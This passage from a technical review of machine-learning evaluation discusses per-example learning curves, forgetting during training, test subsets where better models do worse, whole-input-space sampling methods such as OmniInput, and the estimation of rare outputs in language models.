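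Σ_j ρ_j · (πρ_j/λ_j) = π · Σ_j ρ_j²/λ_j.

The last sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the ρ_j and the λ_j each add up to 1. In the example, the average probability of "cat" for a real cat rises from 0.60 to 0.66, even though the learner's accuracy on cats falls.

The softmax profile is therefore a fairer test of the Bayesian theory than the accuracy profile. Kaplun and colleagues also scored the profiles for the probability of the correct label and for entropy. Both measures showed falls in correctness or certainty for networks trained from scratch, and both became much more monotone with pretraining. Even on this test, one picture cannot refute the theory, because its guarantees are averages over all the cases that the prior allows, and an unusual cat can mislead even an ideal learner.

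Kaplun and colleagues suggest two explanations for the falls, which could both be true. Theories of learning may be too simple, or training in practice may be worse than it could be, perhaps because a new network in effect starts with the wrong prior. Weaker networks get these items right, so the items can be learned. The effect of pretraining fits the second explanation, since pretraining happens before the network sees the task and changes what it tends to learn.

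A wrong prior can even make average performance worse as data accumulate. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) describes this problem for Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for fitting curves. One proposed remedy is to adjust the prior during learning, using the data to estimate how quickly the curve varies and how much noise there is.

Some newer theory allows accuracy to fall. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) studies classifiers trained from starting weights close to zero. It proves that once such a classifier gives the same answer as its final version on a training example, that answer never changes. The classifier can therefore go from right to wrong on an example only if its final version gets that example wrong. This would explain a single lasting fall, but not an example that a network gets right, then wrong, then right again.

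### Dependence on training time

Kaplun and colleagues cite earlier work in which training time, data and model size had broadly similar effects, but they did not compute profiles for data or model size. Training time is also tied to the learning rate, which in the ImageNet runs dropped to a tenth of its value after 30 passes and again after 60. If an item's profile bends near one of these drops, the cause could be the schedule rather than the networks' growing accuracy. Plotting against global accuracy does not remove this ambiguity.

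Profiles that used the amount of data as the resource would test this, because each network could complete its whole schedule. The best evidence currently comes from language models.

### Single tokens in language-model training

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) followed the loss on a million tokens through five pretraining runs. The loss on single tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs, so they were not just noise from the random seed. The models learned common tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them.

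A larger study by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Its average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. They fitted each token's loss at training step a with the curve

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

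Here ℓ_post is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness, and τ, the token's learning time, is the step at its centre. Drops at different times had similar shapes, so how fast the average loss fell at a given step depended mainly on how many tokens had learning times near it. In the examples followed through three runs, each token's loss dropped at about the same time in every run.

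For text, then, the smooth average seems to come from many separate steps, rather than from every token improving gradually or from runs learning the same token at very different times. But each fitted curve has only one step, so it cannot represent a token that the model learns, forgets and learns again. Such reversals are possible even though the fitted curves add up to nearly the right average loss, because they could cancel out if they happen at different times.

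Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with other resources, training 50 models on between 1 and 35 billion tokens and 60 models with roughly 0.4 to 6 billion parameters. The loss on single tokens again dropped in steps, and the distribution of learning times again accounted for the average curve. This supports the assumption that different resources have similar effects, at least on the shape of the curves. A stricter test would be to check whether models learn the same tokens first whichever resource increases.

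### Questions that flip between right and wrong

Declines are easier to see when researchers track answers to benchmark questions. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens. Many questions kept switching between right and wrong until late in training. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

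Their measure is the average absolute change in score between neighbouring checkpoints. For a question marked right or wrong, this is the share of steps at which the mark changes. Unlike the non-monotonicity score, it counts rises as well as falls.

There was only one run of each size, so a question whose answer keeps switching between right and wrong might have a constant pointwise accuracy near 50%. Nishida and colleagues found that the answers became steadier when they averaged the weights of up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints or took a majority vote among them. Both methods would have this effect if many of the switches were noise around a slow trend.

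Grouping similar questions is another way to reduce noise without repeating the training. Su, Wu and colleagues tracked 16,239 benchmark questions through single training runs of six language models (*What Improves During Pretraining?*, 2026). They sorted the questions using eight other models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. They called a question temporally variable if the probability of the question and its answer varied a lot between these eight models, relative to its average.

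Four of the six models had checkpoints from very early in training, and at that stage they did about equally well on variable and stable items. By the end of training, accuracy was higher on the variable items in 34 of the 36 combinations of six models and six benchmarks. The average gap was 7.3 points, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Part of this gap reflects difficulty. It fell to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues adjusted for the average probability the eight models assigned to each item, and to 1.4 when they also adjusted for how well those models answered it. The adjusted result was strongest on tests of knowledge. Items within a group can still change in opposite directions without this showing in the group's curve, as can also happen with a benchmark score.

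### Answers lost in later training

Fine-tuning can make a model fail problems it used to solve, even as its score rises. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. At the end of training, the model solved 39.7% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench, but it had solved 58.7% at one or more of eight checkpoints. It therefore failed 19.0% of the problems at the end despite having solved them earlier.

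That figure overstates forgetting, because a model that always has an even chance of solving a problem will almost certainly solve it at least once in eight tries. Guessing adds to the overstatement on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options, the same model answered 74.7% of questions correctly at one or more checkpoints and 33.8% at the end. Independent random guesses at eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of questions.

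A correction for guessing comes from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If its accuracy is a before training and b after it, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

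(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b).

The first factor is the share of questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is the share it gets wrong afterwards.

This correction removes most of the apparent forgetting in one result from Li and colleagues. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, scored 36.9% on GPQA, compared with 35.4% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But on 15.7% of the test questions, it was wrong where the earlier model had been right. Subtracting the formula's 0.646/3 × 0.631, or 13.6%, leaves only about 2 points. On MATH-500, where the model must write out its answer and is unlikely to guess it, it lost 2.4% of the problems while its score rose from 82.0% to 89.8%.

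Gains and losses also occur together when developers continue pretraining on newer text. Across 191 comparisons, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Both gains and losses rose with the learning rate. The models gained more than they lost in 82% of the configurations, so the average could rise even while they lost many correct answers.

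A model may still know the answer to a question it no longer gets right. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialized for programming had become worse at following instructions. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then continue with code, sometimes including further answers, so the marking program could not easily identify the model's chosen answer.

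## Test sets on which more accurate models do worse

Better models would score lower than weaker ones on a test set with enough items that weaker models get right and better models get wrong. Kaplun and colleagues built such a test set in 2022. A year earlier, a large study had found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Accuracy on the line

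Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on data from the same source as their training data and on data from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a line. For 949 models trained on CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.1% of the variation in accuracy on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but with pictures from ImageNet. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, a line explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on images from later years. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line, and training for longer or on more data moved a model along it.

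Models usually score lower on the new data, but the line relating accuracy on the original and new data predicts how much lower. The line is straight only after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 84% to 98% covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 84%.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. An input is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs are normally distributed around yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, answers with the sign of θ·x, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, αμ + βΔ replaces μ and γσ replaces σ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Then

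Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ).

The first term is a straight line through the origin. The second is the deviation from that line, which is small because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003. This argument requires Δ to be independent of the models. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knew the models could choose a Δ that breaks the linear pattern.

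Some ordinary datasets were also exceptions, with a weak but not inverse relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise, the linear fit explained only 44% of the variation.

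Many researchers took the line as evidence that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but causes errors elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand might classify any animal on grass as a cow.

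### CIFAR-10-Neg

Kaplun and colleagues built their test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, in four steps:

1. They started with the CINIC-10 test set.
2. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures with captions, on the CIFAR-10 training set and discarded every CINIC-10 picture that it got wrong.
3. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and gave each remaining picture a non-monotonicity score, which adds up the falls in its accuracy as the networks improve.
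4. They kept the 100 pictures with the highest scores in each class, for a total of 1,000.

As networks trained from scratch improved from 60% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of CINIC-10, fell by about 20 points. Yet accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole follows Miller and colleagues' line almost exactly.

The CLIP filter matters because wrong labels can make better networks seem to fail, as in the BERT comparison. A label that matches CLIP's prediction is unlikely to be grossly wrong, but some ambiguous pictures may have passed the filter.

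Pretrained networks did not show the reversal. CLIP and ImageNet-pretrained versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 improved on both test sets. The CLIP result follows partly from the filter, which guarantees that the fully fine-tuned CLIP model gets 100% on CIFAR-10-Neg. The ImageNet result also needs caution because CINIC-10 takes its pictures from ImageNet, so the networks may have seen some of the test pictures during pretraining.

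### Searching for large subsets

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched within seven standard out-of-distribution test sets for items on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Their method, OODSelect, uses a table of many models' right and wrong answers to each item to search for a subset of S such items.

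There are far too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each item j a weight s_j between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small improvements, to minimize

corr(in-distribution accuracy, weighted out-of-distribution accuracy) + λ(S − Σ s_j)².

The correlation is calculated across models, after a probit transform of both accuracies. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search for many values of S and called a relationship inverse if the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

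They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each test set, using more than 35 designs, with and without pretraining. The image models ranged from AlexNet to recent vision transformers, and the text models included BERT and GPT-2. The table shows the largest inverse subset for each test set.

| Test set | Models | Items | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, all items | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
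|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
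| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the X-ray subset contains more than half of its test set, but the reversal there is strong, with a correlation of −0.97 even at 40,000 X-rays (56% of the total). Random subsets of the X-rays had correlations close to the full set's unless they were very small.

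The results for PACS and hospital 5 are much weaker. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions did not change when they used rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few models with extreme accuracies, but the rank correlation is positive on these two subsets. The ordinary correlation for PACS is also only −0.30, with a standard error of 0.17.

In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This overstates the evidence, because a correlation of −0.46 does not mean the best model becomes the worst. A correlation alone also does not show how many points of accuracy are lost.

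Better models can also do worse on a large subset even when weaker models beat them on only a small share of its items. Suppose two models answer 100 items. The better model gets 20 right that the weaker one gets wrong, the weaker one gets 10 right that the better one gets wrong, and they tie on the other 70, so the better model leads by 10. If we remove 11 of the 20 items that only the better model got right, the weaker model leads by one on the remaining 89, although it beat the better model on only 10 of them. OODSelect can likewise enlarge its subsets with items that barely distinguish the models, and even with some on which better models do better.

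### Choosing items after seeing the results

A search over so many subsets could find a reversal in pure noise. Suppose that 1,000 models answer 10,000 questions by tossing coins. For each question, chance will produce a slight correlation between answering correctly and accuracy on some other test. If we keep only the questions with negative correlations, about half of them, the models' average score on those questions will have a correlation of about −0.87 with their accuracy on the other test. This happens because the slight negative correlations add up, while much of the remaining noise averages out. With 1,000 new coin-tossing models, the expected correlation on the same questions is zero.

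Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against chance patterns by dividing the models at random. They used 60% to select the items, 20% to choose the best settings for the search, and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. A pattern that arose only by chance in the first 60% would not be expected to appear in the last 20%.

The check would be too easy to pass if the last group contained models similar to those used for selection, such as ResNet-152 and ResNet-50. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with no model family in both groups, so ResNets, for example, appeared in only one. The reversal became weaker but did not disappear. Their example is the X-ray data, which had the strongest reversal before this change.

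OODSelect chooses particular X-rays, and the correlation is then calculated on those same X-rays rather than on a separate set. The result should hold for new models of similar kinds, but it does not identify which future patients the better models would misdiagnose. That would require a rule that describes the subset and a test of the rule on new patients.

The OODSelect subsets were compared with the items that the models most often got wrong, but faulty labels and items that are merely hard were not removed. An item that nearly every model fails cannot separate good models from bad ones, and the correlation on the hardest items was usually near zero. For Hospital 5, however, the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 hardest images and 0.26 on the OODSelect subset of the same size.

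This comparison does not rule out faulty labels. Weak models sometimes match a wrong label by accident, so a mislabelled item may not be among the most often missed, and accuracy on it falls as models improve. OODSelect searches for this pattern, and most of the questions with declining accuracy that Land and Bikel flagged had wrong or debatable labels.

Different labelling rules could also cause a reversal. The X-ray datasets differ in their annotation guidelines, among other things. A model that has thoroughly learned the rules used for its training data would be marked wrong wherever the new hospital's rules differ.

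A further experiment helps to separate these explanations. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which link pictures to text, without training them on any of the tasks. Models that were more accurate on the in-distribution data were still more accurate on the selected items, with correlations of at least 0.62. Plainly wrong labels should lower the score of any model that gets better at the task, so this result is some evidence against them as the main cause. The result is consistent with both spurious correlations and different labelling rules, since a model would learn either from training on the task. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust, because the models' training data may have included all of the pictures, or may differ equally from both groups of pictures.

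A useful control would be to run OODSelect on new items from the same source as the training data. Kaplun and colleagues found items in CIFAR-10's own test set on which accuracy falls as models improve overall, and Zhong and colleagues found such items in MNLI, so this reversal can occur without a change of source. If OODSelect found equally large subsets with this reversal in same-source data, the size of the subsets it finds in data from other sources would be weak evidence of spurious correlations that differ between sources.

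Salaudeen and colleagues made their main claim more cautious between versions. They wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of items, then changed this to "can be" in the abstract published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### What the selected items have in common

If better models fail on these items because of a shared shortcut, the items should have something in common. Salaudeen and colleagues ran a separate search for each subset size and found that the resulting subsets overlapped much more than random ones would. This overlap does not show what the recurring items have in common.

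In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones included centred bobcats in daylight. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead chose the pictures that CLIP represented as farthest from the training data, the correlations were often positive, so unusual appearance alone does not explain the reversal.

Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models write captions for the pictures and suggest how the selected items differed from the training data. Some suggestions were plausible, such as frost and motion blur for the wildlife cameras, but others were implausible, such as "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. They call the method inconsistent.

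The chest X-rays came with medical and demographic records, which allowed a better check. The models were trained on four collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, from a single institution. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart).

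Their evidence for this is indirect. They compared the selected X-rays with the whole test set and found that 68% of the selected X-rays had the label "Pleural Other", against 61% overall. They also found significant differences in sex, race and the presence of medical devices, but did not list an enlarged cardiomediastinum among the significant differences. The share with no abnormality was almost the same, at 39% and 38%, so the search had not simply picked out healthy or ill patients.

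These percentages cannot all be shares of the same group, because if 39% of the selected X-rays show no abnormality, at most 61% can show a pleural condition. The pleural percentages may cover only the X-rays for which someone recorded a pleural label.

Even if the figures are right, a higher share of pleural patients in the subset does not show that better models do worse on pleural patients in general. The subset also contains other patients, who could account for the reversal. A direct test would measure each model's accuracy on all patients with a pleural condition and compare it with the model's in-distribution accuracy. This would not require searching for a subset, because the medical record defines the group.

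### Reversals without a search for items

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found whole test sets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. For Camelyon17, they took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their seed and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. As the number of passes changed, a network's accuracy at the familiar hospitals and its accuracy at the new one usually moved in opposite directions.

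The range of accuracies was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The pattern was much clearer with these classifiers, as accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones and then fell. They also found inverse relationships, to different extents, on four of five other datasets, where they used only standard training methods.

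They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because those studies tested too narrow a range of models. When they kept only the standard models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern vanished. The remaining models had similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals but different accuracy at the new one, which looked like underspecification.

Teney and colleagues chose which models to compare, though they did not choose test items after seeing the results. They examined each network's versions separately and set the strength of the penalty to give a wide range of accuracies. The correlation on Camelyon17 was strongly positive across Salaudeen and colleagues' 944 models, which varied much more in design. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on the models compared as well as on the data.

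Researchers can avoid both kinds of choice by defining the groups of items before training any models. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) did this for text classification, using mentions of actors as the misleading cue. It compared standard training with invariant risk minimization, a method meant to reduce reliance on such cues.

| Test items | Standard training | Invariant risk minimization |
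|---|---|---|
| No misleading cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

If the three groups are the same size, standard training has the higher average, 73.4% against 70.4%, but it is about 10 points worse when the cue contradicts the label. These figures are averages over only three seeds, but they show a failure that is not visible in the overall score.

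### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks cannot show whether a model relies on harmful shortcuts. If cows stand on grass in both the training and test pictures, a model that relies on grass to recognize cows will do well on both. Better training then raises both scores, even though the model would fail on a cow at the beach.

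An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a benchmark is suitable only if the misleading pattern reverses in the new data or becomes a sufficiently weak signal there. It also shows that the two accuracies do not have a strong positive correlation on benchmarks with such a reversal.

By this reasoning, accuracy on the line is poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless, since the shortcuts may not have lowered accuracy on that particular test. But a benchmark without such a line is not necessarily good, because faulty labels and different labelling rules can also break the line. Researchers who keep only benchmarks without a line will find trade-offs more often than a typical user would.

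Salaudeen and colleagues argue that relying on a correlation can harm the people it does not fit, even when it holds across the new data as a whole. Gender and occupation, for example, are correlated in both training data and real-world test data, so a system that relies on this correlation may score well on both while making worse recommendations for people in jobs that are unusual for their gender. They acknowledge another view, that such a correlation should not count as spurious and a model is right to use it because it improves average performance.

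## A network's outputs over all possible inputs

Every comparison so far used test items that someone had chosen. A network also gives an output for every other possible input, and some researchers have tried to measure those outputs without choosing any items. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1,888, different images.

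In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed estimating how many possible images lead to each output value. They studied networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones. Such a network computes a single number, the logit z, and classifies the image as "1" if z is positive and "0" if it is negative. The further z is from zero, the more confident the classification. The output distribution ρ(z) is the number of possible images with logit z.

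### Counting states as physicists do

Physicists have a similar problem. A block of magnetic atoms has a vast number of possible arrangements, each with an energy. The density of states is the number of arrangements at each energy, and its logarithm, S, is the entropy. Liu and colleagues treat an image as an arrangement and the logit as its energy, so they can use a sampling method from physics.

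Drawing images at random finds the common outputs but almost never the rare ones. Suppose a network outputs the number of white pixels in a 5 by 5 black-and-white image. Of the 33,554,432 possible images, 5,200,300 have 12 white pixels, so a random draw has a 15% chance of giving the output 12. Only one image is entirely white, so the chance of giving the output 25 is about 1 in 34 million. For images with 784 pixels and 256 shades, no computer could draw enough random images to find the rare outputs.

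The Wang-Landau algorithm, which two physicists published in 2001, makes a random walk spend equal time at every output level. It doesn't need to know the counts in advance, because it estimates them as it goes:

1. Divide the range of outputs into levels. For each level, set an entropy estimate S and a visit counter H to zero.
2. Start from some image and propose a small change, such as a new shade for one random pixel.
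3. If the change would move the output from level z to level z′, accept it with probability min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′))). The walk therefore always accepts a move to a level with a lower estimate and often refuses a move to a higher one.
4. Add a fixed amount, ln f, to S for the level where the walk now is, and add 1 to that level's H.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are spread roughly evenly over the levels.
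6. Set H back to zero, halve ln f, keep S, and start again from step 2.

The small example shows why the visits even out. There are 53,130 images with 20 white pixels and 12,650 with 21. From an image with 20, a random flip adds a white pixel 5 times in 25, and the walk always accepts it because images with 21 are rarer. From an image with 21, a random flip removes a white pixel 21 times in 25, but the walk accepts it only with probability 12,650/53,130, or 24%. Each move therefore has a 20% chance of happening from its starting level, so the walk visits the two levels equally often.

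This version works badly on a trained network, because changing random pixels in a noisy image nearly always produces more noise. Liu and colleagues ran it for 60 million steps, about 10 days, and it explored only logits from about −55 to −53. Their gradient-based version calculates how the logit would respond to a change in each pixel and favours changes that lead to levels with low estimates. To correct for this preference, they multiply the exponential in step 3 by q(x|x′)/q(x′|x), where q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing image x′ from image x. The gradient-based version covered logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

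### What the counts looked like

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a network for 5 by 5 black-and-white digits, which are small enough that they could also run every possible image through the network. The method's output distribution almost exactly matched the one from running every image.

Liu and colleagues then applied the method to a small convolutional network, which scans an image with local filters. The network classified 97.8% of the MNIST zeros and ones correctly. Test images had logits between −20 and 12, but the most common logit across all possible images was about −55, so the network confidently labels most possible images "0". Liu and colleagues looked through hundreds of sampled images, including ones with the same logits as real digits, and found no recognizable digits. Images with higher logits tended to have darker backgrounds, which suggests that the network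 relies on the background.

The counts are less reliable. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with logit 18 are rarer than those with the most common logit by a factor of e^5,500. But there are only about e^4,347 possible images, so the ratio between the counts at two non-empty logit levels can't be larger than that. The estimate is therefore off by a factor of at least e^1,150. They acknowledge that they have no proof that the combined method converges. The sampler had not converged for a ResNet-18 with 100% test accuracy, and they drew no conclusions about that network's output distribution.

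### Precision and recall over the whole space

Accuracy is useless on this space because almost no possible image looks like a 1, so a function that always answered "not 1" would be right practically every time. *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the same sampler, therefore measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of images the network labels "1" that look like a 1, and recall is the share of all images resembling a 1 that the network labels "1".

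The sampler estimates ρ(z) and collects example images at each level. People then score each image from 0 (not a 1) to 1 (clearly a 1), and r(z) is the average score at level z. If the network answers "1" whenever the logit is at least λ, then

precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), with both sums over z ≥ λ.

Recall is proportional to the top sum. Calculating it exactly would require the total number of images that look like a 1, which nobody knows. But that total is the same for every network, so the top sums are enough to compare the networks' recall.

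Here is an invented network with three levels:

| Logit | Relative number of images | Average human score | Precision if the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 11 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.05% |

The most common output level above the threshold almost completely determines the precision. In real networks, the number of inputs can differ by much larger factors between neighbouring levels, so the precision at a given threshold may depend on the few dozen images that people scored at one level.

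Liu and colleagues compared networks that were nearly perfect on the ordinary test. They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve (100 is perfect) on ordinary test sets, using real ones as positive examples and various other images as negatives.

| Network | Against zeros | Against clothing | Against Japanese characters | Against EMNIST characters | Over the whole space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
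| ResNet trained with added noise | 100.00 | 99.11 | 93.93 | 95.10 | Probably the best |
| Fully connected network | 100.00 | 99.42 | 92.03 | 90.68 | Second best |
| ResNet trained to generate ones | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.87 | Fairly good precision, low recall |
| Convolutional network | 99.81 | 98.87 | 93.93 | 79.42 | Precision near zero |

The ordinary test against zeros did not reverse OmniInput's order for any pair of networks, but it missed or understated some differences. The noise-trained ResNet and the fully connected network tied on it, with 99.95% accuracy each, while OmniInput separated them. The convolutional network did slightly worse than the others on the ordinary test, but OmniInput showed it to be almost useless on this space. Several pairs ranked in one order on unfamiliar images and in the opposite order over the whole space. The generative ResNet beat both the noise-trained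 ResNet and the fully connected network on all three sets of unfamiliar images but probably ranks below both over the whole space. The fully connected network beat the noise-trained ResNet on clothing but probably ranks below it over the whole space. The convolutional network beat the fully connected one on Japanese characters but did far worse over the whole space.

The fully connected network's second place depends partly on the people who judged the images. Its high-logit images look like zeros with the background and foreground swapped, but people gave them an average score of 0.73 at logit 17. When three people scored the same images, their scores differed somewhat for every network except the convolutional one.

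An automatic score could not replace human scoring. Liu and colleagues tried the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better matches. The distance was 346 for images from the convolutional network, which people scored 0, and 360 for images from the noise-trained ResNet, which people scored 0.9.

OmniInput was also applied to DistilBERT, a small language model that judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy. The inputs it rated strongly positive were strings of unrelated words that included a few terms such as "dazzling". Precision was again close to zero.

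### Noise, samplers and reuse

Nearly all possible images are noise, which few users will ever give a digit classifier. Liu and colleagues argue that all inputs should still count equally when nothing is known about future ones, and that an attacker may use patterns that look like noise. But an attacker doesn't choose images uniformly at random either. A network that fails only on one carefully made pattern would look perfect under OmniInput, because that pattern is a negligible part of the input space.

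The networks were also never trained to recognize noise. A classifier trained only on zeros and ones learns which of the two an image is more likely to be, assuming it is one of them. Liu and colleagues accept this explanation and argue that a reliable classifier would also need to learn what real inputs look like, as generative models do.

The results also depend on the sampler. For a network trained on photographs of planes and cars, a different sampler produced images that looked much the same. This is some reassurance about the examples, but the comparison does not check the counts, which matter more for recall. Small samples also leave the share of digits uncertain. If 50 images at a level include no digits, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, or it could be 10^−100.

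Images sampled from one network cannot be reused directly for another, because they are spread evenly over the first network's output levels but may all fall within a narrow range of the second's. Weighting each image by the first network's ρ(z) could correct for this in principle, but the weights differ so much that a few images would outweigh all the rest. People therefore have to score new images for each network. With 200 to 600 levels and 40 to 50 images at each, this takes 8,000 to 30,000 scores per network, whereas the labels of an ordinary test set can be reused for every network.

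### Every comparison needs a weighting

OmniInput avoids choosing test items, but it still requires a weight for each input. For any set of weights w(x) that add up to 1, a model's accuracy is Σ w(x)A(x), where A(x) is 1 if the model is right on x and 0 otherwise. A test set of N items gives each item a weight of 1/N and every other input a weight of zero. Liu and colleagues give every possible image the same weight, about 10^−1,888. Even equal weighting depends on how the images are stored, because a different resolution or file format would make different kinds of image common.

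How the inputs are weighted can determine which model scores higher. In the invented table of eight items at the start, models A and C both score 75%, but if the last two items count double, A scores 60% and C scores 80%. If each of two models is right on some input where the other is wrong, either one can be put ahead by some choice of weights. A model scores at least as high as another under every weighting only if it is right on every input where the other is right. Even BERT-Large did not meet that condition against BERT-Mini.

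Counting only the worst case avoids weighting the inputs, but someone must still decide which inputs are allowed. Measuring closeness with test functions involves the same kind of decision, because someone must choose the functions.

### Outputs too rare to appear in a test

For language models, a more practical concern is a harmful output too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) weight inputs by an explicit distribution. They estimate the probability that an input drawn from it makes the model produce a particular token, when the model always chooses the most probable one.

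The experiments used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of input, such as random English words or fragments of code. The true probabilities came from running 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, and the tokens chosen had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 2^16 runs, or 65,536. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would usually miss even the most common of these tokens.

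Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more likely, then weight each input by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and q makes the inputs that cause it 10,000 times as common. About 655 of the 65,536 runs will produce it, and giving each a weight of 1/10,000 recovers the right probability. One method adjusts the probability of the token at each position separately. The other, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

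The other two methods work without searching for inputs that cause the output. Gaussian logit difference measures how far the target token's logit usually falls short of the highest one and extrapolates with a bell curve. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This assumes the two parts are independent.

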